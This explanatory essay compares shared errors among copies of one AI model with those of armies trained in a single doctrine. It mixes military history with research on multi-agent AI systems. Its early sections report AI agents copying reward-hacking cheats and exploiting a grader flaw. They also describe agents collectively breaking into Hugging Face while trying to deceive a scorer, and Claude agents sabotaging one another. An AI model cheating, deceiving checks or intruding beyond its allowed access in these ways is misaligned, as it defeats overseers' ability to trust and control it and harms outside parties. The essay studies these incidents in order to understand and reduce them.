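Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. Another AI agent that reviewed the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate of cheating from 96% to 68%.

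A warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came before the system had accepted anything. In teams with one cheater and no labels on the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but no label showing whether the system had accepted it. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% in networks where the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheat that spreads on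 one task may not spread on another.

### Imitation and shared disposition

Vaid placed the agents in his networks and chose their links, so the gap between 44% and 2% is good evidence of imitation. Copies with unchanged parameters also went from cheating rarely to cheating almost always when only the record changed, which is good evidence of imitation too.

How strongly agents respond to a cheat depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while nearly every copy of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in the same position. Copies of Luna therefore share a tendency to follow a cheat they have seen, and an examiner who tested each copy alone would see little of it. The tendency may also vary among models from the same company. Vaid cites an experiment by other researchers in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more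 often than GPT-5.5 did.

He offers two reasons why a visible cheat has this effect. It may act as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much and why one sentence about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. It may also supply a method, which would explain why agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Perhaps agents find code written by copies of themselves more sensible, or perhaps the experimenters' cheats were clumsier.

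Imitation changed what agents did within a conversation, but most of the change did not pass to a fresh copy. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those still in the conversation where they had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%.

No network mixed different models, so the experiments don't show whether a few agents like Claude Opus 5.5 would have slowed the spread among copies of Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where nobody planted one. While proving theorems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where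 other agents looking for good techniques found the fakes. According to the technology site tbreak, the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents warned their peers or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

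The agents cooperated closely and shared out the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to learn something useful to the others. The investigators think the group achieved several things a lone agent could not have, but they also describe conflicts and find it hard to judge how much the cooperation helped overall.

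The agents were in constant contact, so we can learn little from most of this about how copies coordinate without it. How they met is more relevant. Many agents that could not solve their exercises had begun searching the same shared service for a way to cheat, and they noticed one another there. Copies that could not yet communicate had gone to the same place, much as two captains from one school might choose the same ford. But agents in identical surroundings may have had few other places to look.

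The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not put such a check in place. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the required answer to any of the exercises, but because of this belief it did not simply submit the answers. Much of its work over the following days went into trying to deceive the nonexistent check. That work led to the break-in, because the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

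The mistake probably began as a reasonable reading of a shared source, so several copies could have made it separately. It then spread through the messages. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers in case the scorer disqualified them, so newcomers learned the group's assumption along with its discoveries.

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. These agents were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The figure therefore does not mean that 90% of copies would attack a company if their peers did.

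The agents were also not all copies of one model. Most ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. The investigators could not run the unreleased model themselves, so they could not find out what its copies would have done without the messages. Vaid's experiments were informative because they made that comparison.

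Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks agents became more willing to defer to one another because the company trained them to work under other agents. If OpenAI is right, the copies' imitation came from their common training.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of this, although it had played a small part in the events. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

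### Large teams on one project

Developers have also deliberately put many copies to work together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how copies of Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. They used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and had no other instructions on how to organise themselves.

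The second team had a head start because it received 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, and it also ran on a newer model. The results show that copies can divide a very large job, but they don't show whether being identical helped, because Anthropic did not compare either team with a team of mixed models.

Both projects had problems that stopped whole teams. In early attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of what the project had already done and stopped working together effectively. A platform that showed which pieces were ready for work solved this without a change of model. While preparing the larger run, Martin's team had to stop or restart more than half of its trials with 100 agents because the single machine they shared ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit.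 In an army, these would be failures of staff work and supply, and they would have stopped agents with varied training too.

Mathematics also protects a team from its shared errors better than most work does. A proof checker called Lean tests every step, so agents that all believed a false argument would get stuck, but they could not get it into the proof. Lean does not check whether an intermediate statement means what its writer intended. In the September project, according to Anthropic, the agents checked one another's statements, and copies of the same model might well misread a statement in the same way. But people had written the goal theorem, so a bad intermediate statement could waste effort without making the final result wrong.

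In other kinds of work, the gain from teamwork was less clear. Anderson describes an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group of agents found about as many software security weaknesses as separate agents did with the same amount of computation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and reply, but have trouble dealing with one another as equals.

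Common training did not prevent conflict either. In another of the company's experiments, Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different orders, such as which programming language to convert it to. According to Anderson, they often tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage.

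## Methods of reducing shared error and how well they have worked

Some easy remedies do little against shared error. A majority vote among models repeats whatever mistakes most of them make, and neither drawing fresh random answers nor mixing suppliers eliminated shared error in the panels that Ganesh and colleagues studied. To address the causes, an organisation can correct its doctrine sooner, protect people who doubt it, teach different units different methods, or give them different information. All of these can reduce coherence, some much more than others.

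### Correcting everyone at once

A correction can reach units the same way a common doctrine does, through schools, manuals and orders. On 24 August 1914, the day after the last of the frontier defeats, Joffre sent all his armies a tactical note. He complained that the infantry threw dense masses of men into the line at once and lost them to enemy fire. He told the armies to let the artillery prepare an assault, to advance in looser formations and to dig in as soon as they had taken a position. He would have needed several different notes if each corps had learned its own way of attacking.

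The note cannot explain Castelnau's success at the Charmes gap, which came about a day later. Its effect over the next weeks is also hard to judge, because Joffre was dismissing many of his generals at the same time and his officers had long treated regulations as optional.

By 16 April 1915 the French army had a full doctrine for trench warfare. The historian Jonathan Krause (British Journal for Military History, 2019) finds the speed startling. In August 1914 French infantry had often attacked without waiting for their artillery. Under the new doctrine, artillery was to destroy defences, silence enemy batteries, support the assault and bombard enemy troops. The doctrine also treated telephone links between infantry and artillery as essential, although before the war each battery had only 500 metres of wire.

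The doctrine made the *rolling barrage* standard. Gunners laid a curtain of shells in front of the infantry and moved it forward at a set pace. The infantry followed close behind so that they could reach the enemy trench before its defenders came up from their shelters. The idea grew out of a pre-war drill in which each gun fired two rounds, lengthened its range by 100 metres and fired two more, up to eight rounds in all.

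This correction let gunners and infantry work together by timetable after the telephone wires broke, but the shells could leave slow infantry behind. On 9 May 1915 the French 77th Division dealt with this by stopping its barrage at a known German position after ten minutes and waiting for a signal from the infantry. The division gained about four kilometres and took 600 prisoners, though it suffered badly from fire on its flanks. Krause chose this barrage as one of the more successful of the year.

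Porch (2014), in a review of Krause's book on the same battle, objects that the French learned these lessons through 350,000 deaths in 1915, more than in any other year of the war. He also thinks the ideas remained suggestions because the top generals disagreed on how to fight. Note 5779, a short official summary of lessons from 1915, still stated that a breakthrough was possible. Goya notes that the infantry and artillery took years to learn to coordinate properly. The army wrote its correction within eight months of the frontier defeats but took far longer to carry it out.

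The corrections also brought new errors. Goya describes a series of doctrines, each of which the army adopted as a whole:

- In 1915 the infantry was to rush through all the German lines in one go. This failed repeatedly, and the army gave it up after the Champagne offensive that autumn.
- In 1916 the army took one position at a time after long bombardments, on the principle that "artillery conquers, infantry occupies". In the first days on the Somme the French broke through the German front, but the principle left the infantry too little freedom to exploit the gap.
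- In April 1917 General Robert Nivelle went back to the sudden attack with better guns, and the Germans stopped his assault troops at the first position.

When French infantry began to advance over open ground to avoid the narrow communication trenches, the Germans responded by lining those trenches with barbed wire so the attackers could not easily get back in. Revising doctrine quickly reduces how long an army keeps making any one mistake, but if all its units change together, they will also share the next mistake.

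### Weygand's seventeen days

Weygand took command on 19 May 1940, and the Germans attacked his new line on the Somme on 5 June. In between, he told his troops to turn villages and woods into strongpoints that could defend themselves on every side, and to stay in them if tanks drove past. Field guns moved forward to fire directly at the tanks. Generals gave up some control over the artillery, a step the doctrine of 1926 had called an abdication, and the army gave up the continuous line on which the methodical battle depended. A surrounded strongpoint could expect little help from its neighbours.

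South of Amiens and Péronne, the strongpoints held out and French gunners destroyed many tanks. The German command eventually moved the armour there to another sector. Elsewhere the Germans crossed the Somme and reached the Seine within days, and they entered Paris on 14 June. France had about 60 divisions left against roughly 140 German ones, so Weygand had few reserves to send to the strongpoints.

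The troops resisted better than those at Sedan, but the new method was not the only change. By June, French soldiers also knew how the Germans attacked and no longer expected a week's warning.

### Protected dissent

A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack its own side's plans or to play the enemy. Prételat's 1938 exercise in the Ardennes worked like one, and its result was nearly right, but his superiors did not act on it. Joffre likewise left Lanrezac's warning sealed. In both cases the dissenter had spoken up, but the army had no rule requiring someone in charge to listen and reply.

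Israel's military intelligence directorate tried to create such a rule after the surprise of October 1973 by setting up a department to challenge the prevailing assessment. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), from the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, reviews a history of the department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. The department's methods have ranged from arguing the opposite case to reviewing analysts' work as a colleague would.

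Arguing the opposite case is meant to shock people and unsettle their beliefs, and over time it damages working relations. Analysts may then leave the critic out of their discussions, so he learns of new events too late to say anything useful. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a middle way between confrontation and conversation. They also found that the department works best when the head of intelligence trusts its leader. Two other Israeli services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, and a joint body for all the services made limited attempts at something similar, without much success.

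There is no good measure of how many errors the department has prevented. Sternberg and colleagues judge it by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations and state their assumptions, and do not count how often its own assessments came true. That aim is reasonable, but analysts can compete and still all be surprised. The three researchers are also not entirely independent of the directorate, whose head wrote the introduction to their book and gave them an award.

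In October 2023, when the department was about fifty years old, Hamas surprised Israel with a large-scale attack from Gaza. The title of a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, gives the suppression of dissenting views as one reason Israel failed to give warning (Hanauer and Connell (2024), *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). The attack shows that a permanent critic cannot guarantee against surprise, but not that the department was useless, because any surprises it helped to prevent would leave little trace. American intelligence also tried to set up a devil's advocate programme after the 1973 war, which Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, calls largely unknown today.

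Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the results of many of them and found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's plan than when they had only the plan. But in a 2001 experiment the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than people who played the part. An army may therefore gain more by protecting real dissenters, such as Prételat, than by assigning someone to play the dissenter.

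Protecting dissent does little harm to coherence if officers argue before the order goes out and then follow it, because each can still predict what the others will do. They can no longer do so if a dissenter acts on his disagreement, as Sharon did on 9 October 1973.

### Forcing different methods on different makers

Eckhardt and Lee had shown that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. In 1989 the statistician Bev Littlewood and the mathematician Douglas Miller extended their model to programmers who must use different methods. An input that is hard for people using method A may be easy for people using method B. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure on a given input under each method, and e_A and e_B are their averages, then the chance that one program of each kind fails on a random input is

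e_A × e_B + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. This could not happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because all the programmers drew on the same pool of methods.

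The same arithmetic applies to infantry companies. Suppose half of all situations are feigned retreats and half are night attacks. Captains from school A misjudge 18% of the feigned retreats and 2% of the night attacks, and captains from school B do the reverse, so every captain is wrong 10% of the time overall.

| Two companies | Both wrong | One wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same school | 1.64% | 16.72% | 81.64% |
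| One from each school | 0.36% | 19.28% | 80.36% |

If the captains' errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. Captains from different schools are both wrong much less often than that, so they suit a commander who keeps one company in reserve to rescue the other. But they are also both right slightly less often than captains from the same school. Mixing schools always reduces the chance that both are right by as much as it reduces the chance that both are wrong, here 1.28 percentage points, because each captain's own error rate stays the same and the errors are only spread over more days. If a plan needs both companies, captains from the same school are the better choice, and they also have the benefit of knowing what their neighbour will do.

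Under the theory, a mixed pair also never fails together more often than the two uniform pairs do on average, because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative and so θ_A × θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair can still do worse than the better of the two uniform pairs. If school A's captains err 5% of the time in every situation and school B's err 20% of the time, two captains from A are both wrong 0.25% of the time, while the captains in a mixed pair are both wrong 1% of the time. Forced variety therefore helps when the methods are about equally good, but an army with one excellent school and one poor one should send everybody to the excellent one.

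The theory also explains why some variety is useless. Ron and colleagues' coding agents still made the circle mistake when the programming language changed, because the mistake was in the geometry. To force useful variety, a manager would have to tell one programmer to start from the circle through all three points and another to avoid that circle. That requires some idea of where the error might lie, which is hard to guess for people who share a blind spot.

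### Teaching models to disagree

Preference training makes copies of a model more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is partly because the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones. Their remedy is to prompt the model for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and they report no loss of factual accuracy.

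Variety is valuable in itself when a model writes jokes, but on a question with one right answer, such as a diagnosis, it helps only if it makes copies of the model less likely to err together. A longer list of wrong diagnoses is no use. The figures therefore show that a prompt can recover some of the variety that training hides, but not that copies would catch more of one another's mistakes.

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, changed the models' parameters instead. They had several copies of one model work on problems together, then trained each copy on a separate set of the resulting answers. The copies diverged and took on specialised roles, and the group kept improving over more rounds of training than a single model trained on its own answers. This is closer to Littlewood and Miller's two schools, but all the copies began with the same knowledge and produced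 the new training material themselves, so a false belief they all held at the start could survive in every copy.

Tieman and Markou found that models that write less alike share fewer failures, which suggests that this kind of variety could help reduce shared error. But they compared existing models and did not train any to differ.

### Separate evidence

Units can also fail together because they all read the same false report. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies AI agents that vote separately on whether to take a risky action. It borrows an idea from data centres, where engineers avoid keeping every copy of a file on machines that share a power supply. A *fault domain* is the set of voting agents that a single fault can reach.

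One of their examples is a proposal to delete a copy of a shop's orders database. Three queries are still running on it, so deleting it would be unsafe, but a monitoring service wrongly reports none. If three agents all consult that service, they are in one fault domain, and all three may approve. If instead one agent reads the monitoring service, another the network traffic and the third the database's own transaction record, the second and third can see that the database is in use. They outvote the first if they act on what they see.

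He and Yu propose measuring the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers read the same faulty feed, the number is one. They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this number as long as the action still needs three approvals, because the original three can still approve it. They also show that agents using different services can seem independent when both services read the same database, so they advise treating an unknown source as a shared one.

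They simulated groups of three reviewers facing a fault in one source. The table shows how often the group approved an unsafe action.

| Three reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

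These figures follow from the assumptions. The reviewers were random draws, not real models, with a fixed chance of falling for a fault that reached them. The comparison also left out any flaw that copies of a model might share, so it could hardly have found that mixing models helps. It does show how large the effect would be if models accept what they read. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing this with real models but have not yet reported results.

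In the simulation, requiring all three approvals blocked about 11% of safe actions, compared with about 1% when two approvals were enough.

In August 1914, the French armies that relied on Berthelot's filtered intelligence could all be misled by the same errors. Castelnau ended his army's dependence on that intelligence before the Battle of Charmes by taking charge of his own reconnaissance aircraft.

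Separate evidence also makes people disagree more often. When one source was faulty, He and Yu's simulated reviewers disagreed 26% of the time with shared evidence and 91% with separate evidence. This disagreement is useful to reviewers because it is a sign that something is wrong. Captains in the middle of an attack who had separate evidence would have different ideas of where the enemy was. The method is therefore better suited to people who check a decision than to people who have to carry it out together.

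### What can differ between units

By 1918 the French army's infantry tactics had become more varied and its artillery methods more uniform. According to Goya, the infantry had been fighting since 1916 in small groups that could act on their own. The artillery standardised its organisation and methods in 1917, and gunners learned to calculate their aim instead of firing long series of ranging shots. A battery could then arrive at the last moment and support troops it had never met. An infantry sergeant could choose how to take a machine-gun post because he could rely on the gunners to do what he expected. The French army won, but it also had 88,000 motor vehicles to the Germans' 40,000 and a growing superiority in other equipment, so its success is weak evidence for combining the two.

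The same division would have helped North and South. Their captains could safely have learned different ways to cross a field, scout a wood or use a mortar, because neither needed to predict how the other would do these things. But they needed the same rules about who moves when firing breaks out across the ridge, and the same signals, boundaries, timings and overall aim. An agent that disagrees with its neighbours about the aim can do more harm than one that shares their mistakes, as the fights among Anthropic's Claude agents showed.

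It is harder to decide whether both captains should learn the same rule about empty trenches. If South's captain had learned to scout an empty trench before chasing the enemy, the machine guns would have caught only North. But if the enemy really had fled, North would have chased him alone. A brigade could reduce this risk by teaching both captains to stop at an empty trench and scout it, one with a patrol and the other with a drone. Both would then stop at the same place for the same length of time, and they would be less likely to make the same mistake about what lay behind the trench.

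## How copies of one AI model differ from soldiers trained in one doctrine

An army has to work to make its captains think alike, whereas an AI company gets identical copies without effort and has to work to make them differ. Writers disagree about whether this makes the tradeoff between coherence and correlated error sharper for copies than for soldiers, weaker, or about the same. Researchers have measured how often copies err together, but nobody seems to have given copies and soldiers the same test, and nobody has run an AI whose parts were too far apart to consult one another. Each position therefore rests mostly on argument.

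### The case that the tradeoff is sharper

Copies of one AI model start work without the differences in background found among soldiers trained in one doctrine. Soldiers share some precepts but differ in almost everything else. Two captains from one staff college grew up in different places, served under different colonels and read different books, and any of these differences might make one of them stop at an empty trench.

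*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares soldiers' mistakes with those of weapons that choose their own targets. Scharre wrote that people make terrible mistakes in war, but that thousands of them are very unlikely to make precisely the same one, whereas a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of its type. He therefore wants armies to estimate how much damage all the weapons of one type could do before anyone stopped them.

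The damage also depends on how long a weapon can operate and how many targets it can hit. Scharre compares weapons that hunt enemy radars and supposes that each mistakes friendly equipment for a target. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours looking for radars, but it can hit only one. A drone that picked its own targets might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and fire several missiles. If all three carried the same faulty program, the drone would do by far the most harm.

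Scharre gives no measurements of how much human errors vary, and he may overestimate it. In August 1914, German regiments too far apart to hear each other's news shot civilians in reprisal for ambushes, most of which never happened. Copies of a model do not behave identically, although their errors often coincided in the experiments on small language models. Nobody seems to have measured how often captains' errors coincide.

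The argument is stronger when someone is looking for the weakness. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". Under this approach, because so many people write to Claude, it should imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. It should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million means harm. An attacker can exploit this uniformity by trying hundreds of wordings on one copy and then using the successful one on the others, whereas a German general could not test his plans on a French captain beforehand.

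Reid and colleagues see the same danger when a government runs a single model in all its departments. The choice looks cautious because there is only one model to test and control, but any flaw in that model reaches every department.

### The case that it is about the same

The arithmetic of the ten-unit example applies to programs as well as battalions, so people who deploy copies of an AI model face much the same choice as armies and may be able to borrow some of their solutions.

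Reid and colleagues suggest borrowing from organisations, which limit what each employee may do instead of trying to perfect their thinking. Even a skilled analyst needs a signature to spend a large sum, and an agent that misjudges a payment does little harm if it cannot send the money without approval. But they warn against treating agents too much like employees. An agent cannot be held accountable as an employee can, and a manager's intuitions about people may mislead. We expect a good physicist to be competent at mathematics, but a model's skills need not go together like that. Reid and colleagues had little real-world evidence to go on. In July 2025 they knew of no spectacular public failure by a team of agents, though they expected one soon. The break-in at Hugging Face came a year later, although it began in a test and not in ordinary use.

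In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined an economy of copied *emulations*, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. Nobody can make one yet. Copies of the same person would start with the same memories and habits, diverge as they had different experiences, and trust each other more than identical twins do. Hanson still expects their work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking.

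In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson doubts that copies would change everything. Family clans cooperate very well, yet industrial societies suppressed them because clans favoured their relatives and kept people from moving to new jobs. Hanson expects firms and cities to be just as wary of clans of copies and to avoid depending on any one of them. He was worried about nepotism and people in the wrong jobs, not shared blind spots, but limiting each clan's share of the work would also limit the damage from a blind spot.

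Copies can also differ in ways that matter. Tieman and Markou think researchers should compare an agent's whole set-up, including its instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, as well as its model. After a year of different work, two copies with separate notes might be as unlike as two captains from one college. Tieman and Markou tested models without these additions, so they did not measure how much difference the additions make. The difference may be small, because in the panels Ganesh and colleagues studied, reviewers with different roles but the same model still let the same flaws through.

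### Testing copies before use

The best reason to think the tradeoff is weaker for copies is that their owners can find and fix errors in ways no army can. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes this argument about emulations, but it depends only on copying, so it also applies to AI models. An owner can save a copy's state, put it through a staged situation, restore the saved state, change one detail and run the situation again. An army can't do this with a captain, who would remember the first exercise. Because the copies are identical, whatever the owner learns from one applies to the rest.

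An AI subsystem can be tested far more times than a regiment can rehearse. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, it will pass n random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After three million tests without a failure, its owner can therefore be fairly confident that it fails less than once in a million cases. At 1,000 decisions a second, those tests would take 50 minutes.

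This calculation holds only if the tests resemble the situations the subsystem will meet. If nobody thinks to include an empty trench with machine guns aimed behind it, a model can pass three million tests and then fail at every such trench. The people who write the tests often work for the company that trained the model, or learned from the same books, so they may well miss the same situations. A French staff that believed the Germans needed two weeks to reach the Meuse would have written its exercises on that assumption. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether a simulation covers everything that could happen in use, and think no simulation can fully predict what will happen.

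General Prételat's 1938 exercise partly answers this objection, since he had the same training as the colleagues whose mistake it exposed. But an AI company could ignore such a result, as his superiors did.

Copies might also behave differently if they can tell a test from real work. Hanson imagines emulations that agree to occasional simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. An emulation that meets something strange will then suspect a test and be especially loyal and reliable. This might deter a copy from cheating, but it would not prevent an honest mistake, such as mistaking a trap for a retreat.

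### One update for every copy

Once the owner of a model has a correction, it can send new parameters to every copy, and each copy changes as soon as it loads them. An army can take years to absorb a major change in doctrine, and a colonel can teach his own version instead.

Shulman would also replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short period of work, so that experience could not change its values. He thinks a government could staff an army or a police force with billions of copies in this way. But replacing a copy also erases what it learned, including any evidence that its training was wrong, and so removes the dissent that correction depends on in March's model. A force that reset its copies every evening would need to collect their reports before each reset and have someone read them.

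An update can also spread a new mistake to every copy at once, as several French army doctrines spread new mistakes to its units between 1915 and 1917. A company can reduce this risk by trying the update on a few copies first, though its copies will follow two different doctrines during the trial.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan". He expects such a clan to avoid many of the quarrels that slow human organisations down. Shulman agrees, but notes that this would make it more likely that emulations with objectionable values take over the world, which Bostrom also fears. If the copies' shared error is in their values, none of them will dissent or have any reason to report it.

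To enforce treaties, Shulman proposes that two governments that distrust each other send joint teams of inspectors, in which every member could raise the alarm independently. Each team would include copies of both sides' AIs, because copies from one side might all keep the same secret.

### Twenty light-minutes away

A subsystem can't use an update until it arrives. Suppose an AI system has a subsystem that makes 1,000 decisions a second and is 20 light-minutes away, nearly as far as Mars gets from Earth. If the subsystem sends a report and the centre replies at once, the correction arrives 40 minutes after the report left, and the subsystem has made 2.4 million decisions in the meantime. Shorter distances matter much less, as the table shows for signals at the speed of light.

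| Distance | Time before a reply can arrive | Decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 0.001 seconds | 1 |
| Halfway around the Earth | 0.13 seconds | About 130 |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | About 2,600 |
| 20 light-minutes | 40 minutes | 2.4 million |

In August 1914 Joffre sent out his tactical note four days after the defeat at Morhange. A French captain who made one important decision every ten minutes for 16 hours a day would have made about 400 in that time. The distant subsystem would get its correction 144 times sooner, but it would make about 6,000 times as many decisions before anyone could correct it.

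Whether the time or the number of decisions matters more depends on the task. If the subsystem is steering a vehicle towards the wrong place, its 2.4 million decisions amount to one mistake. If each decision approves or refuses a different payment, and 5% of payments fall in its blind spot, it will get 120,000 wrong.

Anders Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* argues that the important factor is how long a signal takes compared with one step of local work. He calculates that a computer the size of the Earth could keep all its parts in step at no more than about 25 steps a second. A larger or faster system could still work as a hierarchy of subsystems, each in step internally and exchanging slower messages with the others. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to hold a normal meeting.

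Delay would therefore matter little to a distant subsystem that had to decide only once a day, since it could ask every time. A fast subsystem could ask before taking any action it could not undo, and carry on with its other work while it waited for a reply.

The figure of 2.4 million also depends on the subsystem reporting its mistake immediately. A subsystem cannot report a mistake it has not detected, so the delay begins only when somebody notices. Noticing can be slow even at close range. In Scharre's account of the first 13 seconds of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the automatic safety systems and the operators responded quickly, but neither dealt with two valves that were in the wrong position, because a repair tag covered one warning light and another had failed. At the centre of an AI system, a copy of the same model might read the distant subsystem's report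 and miss the same mistake.

A warning can still protect other subsystems if they meet the same trap later. The French had two days between Morhange and the disaster in the Ardennes, enough time to send a warning by telegram, but Joffre did not write his note until both battles were over. If all the subsystems meet the trap within 20 minutes, a warning from the first cannot reach those 20 light-minutes away in time to help.

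Distance also complicates the update. If each site switched to the new parameters on arrival, the nearest would switch 20 minutes before the farthest, and in the meantime the sites would predict one another wrongly. The centre could set a time for everyone to switch together, but it would have to allow 20 minutes for the update to reach the farthest site, 20 for the confirmation to return, and another 20 for an order to cancel if a site fails to confirm. A safe changeover therefore takes an hour, during which a subsystem makes 3.6 million decisions with parameters its owner knows are faulty.

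### When a subsystem should depart from its training

A subsystem that cannot wait for a correction might do better to ignore its training in some situations. Suppose it estimates a probability p that its trained response is wrong in the present case. Departing from that response gains G if it is wrong and costs C if it is right, mainly because neighbouring subsystems expected something else. On average it pays to depart when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

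p > C / (C + G)

If the neighbours rely heavily on the trained response, so that C is nine times G, the subsystem should be more than 90% sure before it departs. If C and G are equal, 50% is enough. If nobody relies on the response and following it could be disastrous, so that G is nine times C, 10% is enough. The rule therefore supports the division already suggested for North and South, in which each unit chooses its own methods but follows common rules for whatever its neighbours rely on.

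The weak point of this rule is that the subsystem's estimate of p comes from its training, so in a blind spot it will be confident and wrong. Permission to depart therefore helps mostly in situations that the subsystem can recognise as strange.

A subsystem can avoid part of this problem by comparing its results with what it expected. If it expects 1% of its actions to fail and 100 of the last 1,000 have failed, something is wrong, even if it can't identify the cause. It would detect this after a second's work. The speed that makes delay so harmful therefore also lets a subsystem find its mistakes quickly, but only when the results of its actions are visible at once. Speed doesn't help when results take months to appear.

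The effect on coherence depends on how the subsystem responds when results are much worse than expected. If all copies have learned to halt and report, a distant neighbour can keep something in reserve in case the subsystem has halted, even before its message arrives. If the subsystem instead retrains itself on its own experience, its neighbours can no longer predict it by working out what they would do in its place, but they would also be less likely to share its errors.

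Retraining copies at many sites over a long period would produce something like separate armies with separate schools. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* discusses how much communication delay a society can tolerate before it splits into smaller units, and gives the example of Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years. Copies with fixed parameters would keep every blind spot they started with, and they would drift apart more slowly than sailors because only their notes and records would differ.

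Anthropic's approach to Claude is one possible compromise between rules and judgement. The company prefers judgement to rigid checklists because rules "might fail to anticipate" some situations, but it also lists a few things that Claude should never do. If distant copies were trained this way, each could count on the others to keep to those limits, even when it could not predict the rest of their behaviour. Anthropic wrote this guidance mainly for a model that deals with people, not for coordinating subsystems that are out of contact.

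Researchers could test such rules on Earth with ordinary computers. They could hold back messages between copies, present the team with situations its training left out, and compare copies allowed to retrain themselves with copies allowed only to halt and report. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.
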